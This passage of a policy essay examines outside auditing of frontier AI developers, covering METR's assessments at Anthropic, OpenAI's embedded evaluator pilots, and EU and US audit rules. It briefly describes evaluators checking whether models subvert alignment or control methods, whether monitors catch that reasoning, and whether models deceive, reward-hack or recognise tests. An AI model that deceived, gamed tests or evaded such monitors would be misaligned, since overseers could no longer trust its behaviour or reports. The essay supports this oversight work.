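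METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, and it added a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

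Anthropic's reason for the redactions is strong in this case. The assessment was about the danger of AI research moving too fast, and a detailed account of how one company had sped up might help others do the same. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own staff and Anthropic's were both very unsure how to read it. Readers lose more when ambiguous evidence is redacted than when the evidence is something everyone would read the same way, because the conclusion depends more on METR's judgment, and other experts can't check that judgment without the evidence.

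METR's other report from that day, its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), shows what an evaluator can do with private documents. It covers the version of the Risk Report that Anthropic published in August. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

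METR had also read the private version of the risk report. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The company's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

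The public statement was true, since 1.97 is less than 2. But most readers would probably have imagined a figure well below 2, and nobody outside the company could have known how close to 2 it was. Anthropic deserves credit for showing METR the private report and letting it publish the comparison.

In a September essay, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argued that it is not, because METR has too few people, Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time, and the two organizations are too close. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thought that rules for accountants would disqualify many people with such ties from auditing their friends.

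METR's November reports are some evidence against the charge that it is too close to be critical, because METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the threshold and revealed how much the company had redacted. But METR still lacks the authority of bank examiners, whom a bank can't dismiss. Anthropic can end its arrangement with METR, although people would notice if it did.

### OpenAI's principles for assessors

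OpenAI began on September 22 by publishing its own view of what outsiders should assess. The document, by Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with external safety experts, named four areas for review and seven principles for the work. Much of it depends on two terms, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. A safety claim is a specific assertion about a model that evidence can test. A safety case combines such claims into an argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of some activity, and it must state its assumptions and the remaining risk.

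In one of the four areas, assessors would examine whether the evidence in the safety cases holds up, whether staff followed the conditions the company had set, and whether training rewards deception, cheating on tests or getting around restrictions. In another, assessors with grey-box access would try to get past the safeguards, for instance to obtain help with biological or cyber attacks. OpenAI expects several assessors to divide the work by expertise. Developers would get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions.

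Here the audited company shapes the scope, much as pymetrics did when its auditors agreed to judge it by the four-fifths rule. This has some merit, because a safety case commits the company to a definite standard in advance, as Christo Wilson's team had recommended. The questions are also demanding. The one about training covers a subject that OpenAI had excluded from the Hugging Face investigation a few weeks earlier.

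An assessor who checks a company's claims may never look at a danger that no claim mentions. If OpenAI also divides the work among several assessors, each could approve its own part while a problem between two parts goes unnoticed. OpenAI wrote that it wants assessors to "identify risks we may have missed". To do that, they need some freedom to choose their own questions and to look at things OpenAI didn't think to offer them.

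### OpenAI's four agreements

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

Apollo is sending six people for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the goal as finding out whether models try to subvert the methods people use to align or control them. In OpenAI's description, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will assess four claims:

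- Training didn't encourage subversion.
- Strong tests don't bring it out.
- Models haven't attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run. The two organizations have also agreed in outline on a later test of OpenAI's monitoring.

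Unlike the others' work, Goodfire's is mainly for OpenAI. Its researchers will study models' internals to help OpenAI monitor and debug training, and will publish some of what they learn. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. He also noted a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The work may well make models safer, but the public should give it less weight as an independent check than the others' work.

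This table compares the main terms. A dash doesn't mean that a contract leaves the term unsettled or that the parties are keeping it secret.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Ongoing; first assessment took 11 weeks | Four months | — | Six weeks |
| Scope | How much AI speeds up research (first assessment) | Four claims about subversion | Misaligned behavior in one large training run | OpenAI's own alignment tests |
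| Models | "Employee-like" access | Selected public and unreleased models and checkpoints | Checkpoints from that run | A handful, at least one of them internal-only |
| Company approves evaluators | — | — | — | Yes |
| Payment | None; free tokens | — | None, under METR's general policy | None; OpenAI covers computing costs |
| Extra access | — | — | — | On request; OpenAI decides |
| Redaction | Anthropic may redact non-public information | OpenAI may request it for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable | OpenAI may redact confidential information | OpenAI may request it for intellectual property and other non-public information |
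| Delay | — | OpenAI may request one | OpenAI may request one | OpenAI may request one |
| Disputes | — | — | — | OpenAI contact, then executives and a board committee |

Apollo's agreement also has an unusual rule about conversations with staff. According to terms Mowshowitz quoted, Apollo can't publish what it learns from them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for two weeks. Apollo could look for the gap in the monitor's logs or ask OpenAI for a formal statement. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so publicly and explain how this limited its conclusions, but it couldn't repeat the engineer's remark.

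The rule is partly reasonable, since lunchtime remarks can be wrong and an engineer may not know all the facts. But it makes information from the most candid source about a company the hardest to publish. It also makes access to logs more important, because logs are the main way Apollo can establish something without OpenAI's help.

### Transluce's six weeks

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published the terms of its assessment in unusual detail. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets Transluce a narrow task, which is to review how well some of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking capture what the models do. Reward hacking means gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task.

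OpenAI first approves the Transluce employees who will take part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some serious inspections also require this kind of approval. As Charnock and colleagues pointed out, countries must consent to the individual inspectors whom the International Atomic Energy Agency sends to their nuclear sites. But it also allows a company to keep out a particular critic, and an outsider would find it hard to tell whether this had happened.

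The work starts in early December. The evaluators can use a handful of models with raw chain of thought, read a large number of transcripts from past training and testing, examine safety-case documents, and run some of their own tests. Its six weeks contain about 30 weekdays. Even without the Christmas and New Year holidays, that is more than the 20 business days in the European code of practice.

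If evaluators working inside OpenAI find that they need something else, OpenAI decides whether they get it. For example, they may suspect that the model's results on a deception test are due only to its recognizing the test, and ask for the training data to see whether it included similar tests. Transluce has promised to report publicly what it asked for, which requests OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions.

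If the evaluators disagree with a decision, they take it to their contact at OpenAI and then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. They can also go to the committee directly. It isn't clear from the announcement whether the committee can overrule the executives on such a dispute. It also isn't clear how quickly the committee would have to respond, which matters because a three-week appeal in a six-week project would be almost as bad as a refusal.

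Transluce then writes its report and has editorial control over it. OpenAI sees the report in advance and can request redactions. Transluce will document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard for evaluators, and can tell the public if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

The most serious restriction is that Transluce can't publish any results about internal-only models. Suppose OpenAI's deception test works well on a released model but misses most deception by a more capable internal one. The public report could include only the first result, so the test would appear to work. Yet the risks of internal models were one of the main reasons evaluators wanted to work inside developers.

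OpenAI may have a good reason for the restriction, since results could show competitors what an unreleased model can do and when to expect it. But OpenAI could protect that information with redactions, as it does elsewhere. A general ban also covers findings that would not help competitors.

The board committee will get the complete, unredacted findings, including those on internal models. This is a valuable safeguard because people with authority over the company will know about a serious problem even if the public doesn't, and executives couldn't easily claim later that nobody had told the board. But the committee is part of the organization being evaluated, and readers can't see what it does with the findings.

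### What a reader can learn from a disclosed refusal

Apollo uses the term "meta-transparency" for an evaluator's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. It called OpenAI's agreement to this an essential part of the pilot. When an evaluator has this right, a report that mentions no problems with access is better evidence that there were none.

Suppose that a developer refuses an important request in 30 of every 100 assessments. If evaluators aren't allowed to mention refusals, a reader of any one report has to assume a 30% chance that something important was off limits. Suppose instead that evaluators may report refusals and do so in 27 of the 30 cases. Of the 73 reports that mention no refusal, only three come from assessments with a refusal, so for a reader of one of these reports the chance falls to about 4%. These 73 reports are much more credible than before,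 even though the evaluators saw nothing more.

Transluce has strengthened this effect by promising to list its requests. If it published a report without the list, readers would have reason to ask why. The promise also gives OpenAI an incentive to grant the requests, since a published refusal could look worse than what the evaluators would have found. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI supplied much more data after the investigators showed how much was missing from their evidence.

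Readers of METR's report on Anthropic know that the company redacted most of the key evidence, so they can treat METR's conclusion as informed opinion and give it somewhat less weight than an argument they could check. They would have been worse off if the report hadn't mentioned the redactions. But they still don't know what the evidence was, and METR said that some of the redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

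An evaluator who knows that the company never shares a certain kind of record may also not ask for it, and the list of requests will then make the company appear more open than it was. Evaluators who hope to be invited back have a further reason to keep their requests modest. It would help if evaluators published a wish list before the assessment starts.

### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on September 12 that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to its internal systems. Two months later Transluce wrote that its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". Transluce is one of the evaluators OpenAI chose, so it's difficult to argue that the pilot fulfills the pledge.

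Several safety researchers made the same complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four organizations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She said interviews matter because employees point out what an evaluator has missed. Apollo's evaluators may speak freely only to people OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, which would probably discourage an employee who wanted to raise a concern privately.

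Von Arx also objected that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. She asked readers to imagine being an "employee" with no Slack who could discuss company information only with approved colleagues. Giving evaluators this access is difficult because, as Charnock and colleagues acknowledged, such messages mix safety matters with personal information and unrelated business plans. OpenAI could give evaluators access to the channels its safety teams use without opening every conversation.

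OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list and can get formal statements about things they learn informally. Ahmad wrote that the company was giving them deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

Her description seems fair, though incomplete. OpenAI provided training checkpoints, raw reasoning and monitoring records, which is more than almost any outside evaluator had a year earlier, and no law required it to. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thought people should be glad of the pilot but also say clearly that it didn't meet Altman's commitment. He noticed that OpenAI presented the program as fulfilling the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments from late September,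 without mentioning Altman's stronger pledge.

A pilot can be a sensible first step toward a larger commitment, because OpenAI has to learn how to supervise visitors and evaluators have to learn its systems. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but they haven't settled the details. Charnock and colleagues recommended that evaluators be present continuously, see what the company's own risk-assessment staff can see, and get anything else they ask for unless the company gives a specific reason to refuse. Anthropic has come closer to this than OpenAI, at least with METR.

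OpenAI's assessors had no reports to show by early December, so only Anthropic's program can be judged by its results. Through its access at Anthropic, METR made a finding about the private risk report that no test of a model could have produced. Anthropic let METR publish a conclusion the company might have preferred to avoid, but kept most of the supporting evidence private, as their agreement allowed.

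## Which rules would take these decisions away from the audited company?

Anthropic and OpenAI largely set the terms on which outsiders work inside them, and either company could change them next year. Companies in many other industries don't have that freedom. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compared 13 systems of audit and inspection, mostly American, covering areas as different as organic food, children's products and clinical trials. In all of them, the auditor has some way to see confidential information. Nursing-home inspectors visit the building, read clinical records and interview people. The firms that verify greenhouse-gas reports in California visit the site and see emissions data.

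In every system where the company picks and pays a third-party auditor, an official body also has to recognize that auditor. Raji and colleagues warned that an audit may work no differently from the company auditing itself if the company chooses and pays the auditor, decides the scope and access, and needn't do much about the result. HireVue's audit came close to this arrangement.

A rule can give any of these decisions to the auditor, a regulator or a legislature. It won't achieve much unless somebody can check whether the company obeyed and the company faces a penalty for refusing. Few current rules for frontier AI meet both conditions.

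### What is law, and what is only a promise?

The best working example of a legal audit duty is the European Union's Digital Services Act, which makes platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the act, such as assessing the risks its service creates. A company that refuses can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

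The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, but lets them use their own staff. The commitment to use outside evaluators is in the general-purpose AI code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign has to show the European Commission in some other way that it complies.

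Signatories promise to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for each serious risk. A developer can skip this if its model is about as safe as, or safer than, an earlier model that has already been through the process. It can also skip it if it starts looking for evaluators early, for instance with a public call lasting 20 business days, and still finds nobody qualified. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

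Both exceptions are sensible, because repeating every test for a minor update would waste the time of scarce evaluators. But the developer first decides whether an exception applies, then explains its reasons in a confidential report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The regulator can therefore check the decision, but the public usually can't. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that break the AI Act up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

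The second exception also depends on what "qualified" and "independent" mean. The AI Office was still asking experts about this in June 2026, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), and has since published a report on the resulting workshop. A strict definition would keep out weak evaluators, but it would also make it easier for a developer to claim that it had found no qualified, independent evaluator.

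California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, leaves developers in charge of any outside evaluation but lets the state's attorney general punish some kinds of audit-washing. The largest developers must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, disclose in a public report how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. These developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models, and a violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million. In 2024, California's legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have required yearly independent audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

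New York's RAISE Act doesn't require outside audits, and it doesn't take effect until January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it to resemble California's law.

The White House Accord includes outside auditors, but it is voluntary. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to hire them by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose auditors before they know the standards those auditors may have to apply.

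| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Outside examination | If the company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | Law, for very large platforms and search engines | Yearly audit | Fine of up to 6% of turnover |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, but a way to comply with the AI Act | Evaluation of models, with two exceptions | Must justify this to the AI Office; possible fine if it breaks the act |
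| California SB 53 | Law | None required | Must disclose how far outsiders took part |
| New York RAISE Act | Law from January 1, 2027 | None required | No penalty for having no audit |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Outside auditor by December 31 | Breaks a public promise |

Many more ideas have only been proposed. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveys state and federal bills, executive actions and industry plans.

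Stricter terms in a voluntary scheme may drive companies out of it, since a rival that refuses audits avoids any embarrassment. A law that covers every developer removes that advantage, but companies may then cooperate grudgingly and supply only what the law lists. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI kept supplying data that no law required it to share, and legislators would have struggled to list all of it in advance.

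### Scope

Under the Digital Services Act, a platform can't choose which of its duties the auditor examines. But many of the duties are vague, such as the duty to reduce "systemic risks" with reasonable and effective measures. The Commission's audit rules require each platform to give its auditor the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance, so a platform can still influence what counts as compliance.

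This was a weakness in the first round of audits, which most platforms published in November 2024. Some auditors relied on the platform's own definitions of unclear terms. Some also gave no conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating, though readers probably wanted an outside opinion on those most. Several reports did include negative conclusions on particular duties, so the auditors weren't simply flattering their clients.

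More precise audit questions would help. Raji and colleagues suggested replacing "Is there bias?" with, for example, "Does this advertising platform violate these provisions of the Fair Housing Act?" They cited a study in which food-safety inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code. In another, Belgian financial auditors made fewer errors after the country adopted more rule-based standards.

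Checklists can also make auditors less skilled. Raji and colleagues found evidence that very detailed standards encourage auditors to tick boxes and stop developing the judgment they need for unusual cases. New York City's hiring audits have a similar weakness because they use a fixed set of calculations.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed a much broader scope for audits of frontier developers. Auditors would look at four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by the AI system, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. They would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally. They could choose their own measures and change the scope when something unexpected came up. That would have let the Hugging Face investigators ask about training, which their agreement with OpenAI excluded. Several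 of the paper's more than 40 co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which might well be hired for some of these audits.

A company could reasonably object to an audit with no fixed limits, because it couldn't predict the cost or prepare its staff. The most practical rule may be a legal minimum scope that no company can narrow, with the auditor entitled to add questions if it justifies them in writing.

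Legislators also have to decide which harms belong in that minimum. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. SB 53 deals only with catastrophic risks, so a developer could comply fully even if nobody examined whether employers were using its model to screen job applicants unfairly.

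### Access

The Digital Services Act gives auditors a legal right to access relevant data and premises and to get answers to their questions. If an auditor can't examine something, it has to explain why in its report. Raji and colleagues considered the lack of such access the most significant weakness in AI auditing. Even when auditors have access, the company shouldn't select what they see. Raji and colleagues cited an analysis which found that the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers missed major violations in its factory audits, partly because managers had screened the information and the interviews.

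Frontier evaluators have no comparable right, but the Commission does under the AI Act. It can demand access to a model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. A developer that refuses can face a fine. This is the strongest access rule for frontier models described here, but the Commission decides when to use it, and an evaluator such as METR can't invoke it.

Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), based on how much an auditor has to take on trust. At AAL-1, the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly draw conclusions about a particular system. They described this level as the peak of current practice and recommended it as a baseline for all frontier AI. At AAL-2, which they recommended as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors use more non-public information, rely less on the company's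 statements and look more broadly at the company.

AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any deception by the company serious enough to affect their conclusions. That would require solving fairwashing, and the experiments on it suggest that auditors are far from doing so. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which relied partly on answers from OpenAI that METR couldn't verify, would be near the bottom of the scale.

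The levels would make audit reports easier to compare, but companies could also use them for audit-washing. "Independently audited to AAL-1" sounds like an achievement, and few buyers would know that AAL-1 is the lowest level. A company that uses the label should have to explain it in the same sentence.

Developers' main objection to deeper access is security, and *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) describes many as hesitant to grant it for this reason. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, supports outside assessments that are "rigorous, secure, and fit-for-purpose", but only "where appropriate", which leaves developers a lot of discretion.

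Raji and colleagues replied that every audit system they studied gives auditors some privileged access, and that this access doesn't have to be direct. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, for example, has companies run their models through a special interface in its facial recognition tests, which protects the models. The interface works well for measuring errors, but it wouldn't let anyone study how a company trains or monitors a model.

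For more sensitive material, Brundage and colleagues suggested letting a few members of the audit team read it on site under a strict non-disclosure agreement, or having AI summarize it. On-site reading seems better for now because GPT-5.6 Sol's summaries were so unreliable in the Hugging Face investigation.

Evaluators need some privacy too, because a developer that can watch every query may learn which weaknesses the evaluators suspect. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* argues that without this privacy, it is hard to fully trust an evaluation's independence or results. But developers want to log evaluators' activity to detect theft. An independent party could keep the logs and open them only if it suspected misuse.

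### Time

Anthropic has signed the EU code, which suggests 20 business days for testing, but METR had only half that time to test Claude Opus 5.5. That doesn't establish a breach, because the figure is a guideline and Anthropic may have relied on other evaluators or on one of the exceptions. Anthropic's report lets the AI Office check whether it did, but the public can't check because the report is confidential.

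If the 20 days were guaranteed, developers could reasonably object that a minor update doesn't need the same testing as a new model. The exception for similarly safe models addresses much of this objection. A developer could also give evaluators access earlier in training, as OpenAI has begun to do, to leave less work for the last weeks before release.

Besides the length of a test, the age of the evidence is a problem. The first platform audits under the Digital Services Act covered a year that began in August 2023, and most of the reports came out in November 2024, so some of the evidence was more than a year old by then. A frontier developer may replace its best model several times in that period.

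Brundage and colleagues wanted each audit finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when those conditions no longer apply. If an auditor had tested a model with a particular safety filter and the developer then replaced the filter, customers could no longer rely on the result. A new model or a serious incident would trigger another review, and automated checks would watch for smaller changes between audits. But the developer is the first to know when something has changed, so unless the auditor has continuous access to the company's systems, the developer decides in practice when a finding expires.

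Continuous access would also help with companies that behave better during an inspection. Raji and colleagues cited a study of 205 English hospitals, which patients rated as cleaner during inspection periods. They also cited a study in which unannounced visits gave better information about care in nursing homes. It's hard to surprise a developer with a pre-deployment evaluation, since the developer has to supply the model, but an embedded evaluator could check a monitoring log on a day it chose.

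### Publication

The Digital Services Act requires a platform to publish its audit report within three months of receiving it. The platform may remove confidential information and details that would endanger security, but it must send regulators the complete version with its reasons for each removal. Regulators can then check whether the platform removed trade secrets or information that was merely embarrassing. METR made a similar check when it read the redacted passages of Anthropic's sabotage report, but unlike the regulators, it can't penalize anyone. If the auditor's opinion isn't fully positive, the platform also has a month to adopt a plan for carrying out the auditor's recommendations or justify not following them.

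Under the EU code, a developer can't delay or block publication of findings by independent evaluators who test a model after its release for more than 30 business days, except in rare cases, such as when publication would materially increase a serious risk. This rule is useful because it gives developers time to fix security holes but sets an end date for the delay. The terms OpenAI published in 2025 for evaluations of unreleased models did not set one.

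The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published in September whose signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, calls for something similar inside companies. Evaluators would have full editorial control and could speak directly to the board. Redactions would have a time limit, and companies could make them only to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety. The letter has no legal force, though Anthropic's and OpenAI's programs meet some of its conditions.

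A company could still commission several audits and publish only the best. Suppose each audit of a faulty system has a 20% chance of mistakenly giving a clean result. If a company commissions five, and the mistakes are independent, it has about a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of getting at least one clean result. Raji and colleagues proposed a public register of audit reports, at least in summary form, which would let readers see the other four audits. The register would work better if companies had to register each audit before it began, because otherwise they could cancel one that was going badly and leave no record of it.

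Brundage and colleagues suggested other safeguards against selective disclosure. Standard contract terms would make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor. Reports would follow a fixed structure that includes the scope, level of assurance and reasoning, so that a company couldn't quietly drop an awkward part. The public might get a redacted version, but the company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, would get the full one. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Giving regulators the full report matters most, because a board may share the executives' interest in good publicity.

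Readers also need to know how an audit came about. An audit card is a standard account of this, which an evaluator can publish separately or inside a system card. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, wanted it to cover six things:

- who the auditors are
- what they evaluated
- how they did it
- what access, time and other resources they had
- who selected and paid them
- who reviewed the work and how readers can ask for corrections.

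The auditors would also state their assumptions, the limits of their work and the reasons for their choices.

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems from 2023 to 2025 to see how much of this was already public. Some reports were by outside evaluators and some by the developers themselves. Each item could get 0, 1 or 2 points. The reports averaged 1.25 for describing what they evaluated, but 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for how the auditors were selected and paid. No report explained when its results would go out of date. The scores measured disclosure, not quality, so a report could get full marks on the review item by stating that nobody had reviewed it.

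Of 21 governance frameworks, including laws and company policies, only eight required or recommended disclosing who selected and paid the auditors, and only two covered the auditors' access. Some evaluators have since begun disclosing more, and METR now publishes much of what an audit card would contain.

Staufer and colleagues acknowledged that a small evaluator may not have time to fill in a card, and that nobody can be sure its contents are true. The extra work seems justified, since a reader can hardly interpret the auditors' results without knowing what access they had. Checking the contents would require a regulator, or at least somebody with the right to see the contract.

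### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

A company that has lost control of the four decisions may still influence the result by choosing an auditor who wants its business. Raji and colleagues found strong evidence of this in other fields. Car owners who can choose where to have their emissions tested prefer lenient garages. In nearly 17,000 supplier audits, auditors were more lenient with suppliers they had inspected before. In a two-year randomized trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, environmental auditors reported more accurately when they were paid from a common fund instead of by the factories they audited. The trial also assigned auditors to factories at random and rechecked some of their readings, so payment may explain only part of the improvement.

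The Digital Services Act keeps the weaker arrangement, in which the platform picks and pays the auditor. It tries to limit the damage by banning fees that depend on the result, barring firms that have recently sold the platform related services, and requiring a change of auditor after ten years. Charnock and colleagues noted that rotation can reduce an evaluator's bias toward a familiar company, but Raji and colleagues found mixed evidence of its benefits, and a new auditor has to learn the company's systems.

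Frontier evaluators have written their own independence standard, AEF-1. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network that Transluce founded and chairs, published it in December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. AEF-1 sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. For example, the developer must not have organizational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest. The standard comes with a checklist, which METR used in its Frontier Risk Report. AEF-1 binds only the evaluators who adopt it, and they fill in the checklist themselves. If a developer refuses the conditions, the evaluator can disclose the refusal or withdraw.

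*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) points out gaps in the conditions on conflicts of interest. The checklist covers whether evaluators currently work for the developer or its direct competitors, but not whether they recently left or have a job offer. METR's November assessment of Anthropic included an evaluator who was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and the answer on the checklist was still "No". Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures for this, but the checklist didn't require METR to make them, and a less open evaluator could have kept quiet.

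He also objected that AEF-1 doesn't expressly stop a competitor from controlling an evaluator, and that it can't deal with an evaluator's hope of being invited back. Scientific journals have handled some of these problems for years. *PNAS*, for instance, treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. A similar rule for AI evaluators would impose almost no burden if it only required disclosure. Banning recent employees outright would impose a much larger one, because many of the people who understand frontier models learned about them at the companies.

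If someone other than the audited company assigned the work, evaluators would no longer have to hope that the company invites them back, a problem that disclosure doesn't solve. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help start. This would weaken the tie between a company and its evaluator, although an industry body seems a poor choice to control the money. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) calls for a clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, modeled on the US board that oversees accounting firms.

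Any such body would soon face a shortage of experienced auditors. If every frontier developer needed a thorough audit each year, the few experienced groups couldn't do them all, and a rush of new firms might be worse than no new firms. Raji and colleagues preferred accreditation to government licensing partly because licensing tends to reduce supply. They also found that training works, based on a randomized trial in which it made food inspectors more accurate and consistent. A regulator could start with the largest developers and add others as more auditors qualify.

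Cost is a stronger objection to these rules for small companies than for large ones. Raji and colleagues cited an estimate that listed companies spend an average of $2.2 million complying with the financial-reporting rules of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the US law that followed the Enron scandal. A frontier developer that spends billions on chips could easily afford that amount, but it might bankrupt a start-up selling résumé software.

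### Testing without permission

Outsiders can avoid the company's terms by testing its product without asking. Researchers and journalists produced some of the best-known findings about biased algorithms this way. The Gender Shades study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found racial and gender differences in the accuracy of commercial face-analysis software. The researchers chose their own scope, took as long as they needed and published what they liked. Before their study, the US government's regular tests of facial recognition hadn't measured demographic differences.

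The company can still threaten outside researchers or shut them out. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist demand to New York University researchers who were studying its political advertising. The German group AlgorithmWatch faced legal threats over its study of Instagram, and the facial-recognition company Clearview AI subpoenaed civil-society groups that had investigated it. Researchers have also worried that companies would use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US anti-hacking law, against people who collect data automatically. An AI developer can also close the account of a researcher whose test questions look like an attack.

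*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) describes how such risks have led to calls for a safe harbor, a promise or law that protects people who test in good faith. It would need to protect them from both lawsuits and account closures, because a researcher with no account can't test anything. Experts at a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* also asked for legal protection for outside evaluators.

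Signatories to the EU code promise not to retaliate against independent evaluators for their testing or findings, as long as the evaluators don't disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use what they find to make threats. But this promise appears among the rules for evaluators whom the developer has accepted under its published criteria, so a researcher who just opens an ordinary account may have no protection.

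The Digital Services Act imposes a firmer duty on online platforms, giving qualifying researchers a right to the platforms' public data. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for several breaches, including obstructing that access. Raji and colleagues had criticized the draft act for reserving special access for academics. They wanted journalists, law firms and public-interest groups to qualify too, because academics may favor new questions over those that matter to the people affected.

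Companies reasonably worry that criminals would pose as researchers. A request for help with a pathogen looks the same whoever sends it, so requiring a developer to keep every such account open would create a serious risk. Brundage and colleagues propose protecting only people who follow established good practice. A developer could also suspend an account while an independent body decided whether the tests were genuine research.

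Even a generous safe harbor protects only the access that outsiders already have. They can test the public version of a model, but they can't see training records or models that the company uses internally. An uninvited researcher could not have discovered the gaps METR found in Anthropic's internal monitoring. In hiring, researchers can send an employer matched fictitious applications and compare the replies, but they can't tell whether the software or a recruiter rejected an applicant.
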